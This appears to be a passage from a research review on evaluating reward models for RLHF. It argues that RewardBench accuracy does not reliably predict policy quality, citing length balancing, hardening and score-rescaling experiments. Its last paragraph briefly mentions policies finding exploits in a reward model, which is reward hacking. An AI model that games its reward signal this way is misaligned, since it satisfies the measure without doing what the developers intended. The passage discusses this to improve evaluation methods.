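A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model has become worse for training. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered RewardBench accuracy by about three points, yet the responses the reward model selected were at least as good. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, and the resulting policy beat the ordinary one 57% of the time. On another, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, but the policy won only 44% of the time. On a third, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and reinforcement learning failed because the policy had little to learn from.

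The most accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy than a less accurate one, though the evidence for this is thin. In another 2024 experiment that Lamparth and colleagues summarize, Ivison and colleagues trained policies with four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. The policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

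Hardening a reward model may do harm even if its accuracy on the test set stays the same. The hardened model may rank the policy's own responses less well, or score them so closely together that the policy learns slowly. Hardening can also improve the policy with little change in accuracy. Tamber and colleagues' high-strength reward model was about as accurate as the ordinary one but led to better policies. In 2023, Shen and colleagues retrained a reward model in a way that changed its accuracy by at most one point, and human raters found the resulting policy more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

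Comparing policies can also mislead if the repair changes the scale of the scores. Suppose hardening halves every score. Accuracy stays the same, but a KL penalty with the same λ now restrains the policy as much as a penalty of 2λ did before. The policy moves less and has less opportunity to find exploits, so the reward model looks harder to exploit even though it ranks responses exactly as before. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a repair, and testing with at least two starting policies from different model families. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, would also help to distinguish a better reward model from a policy that has moved less.
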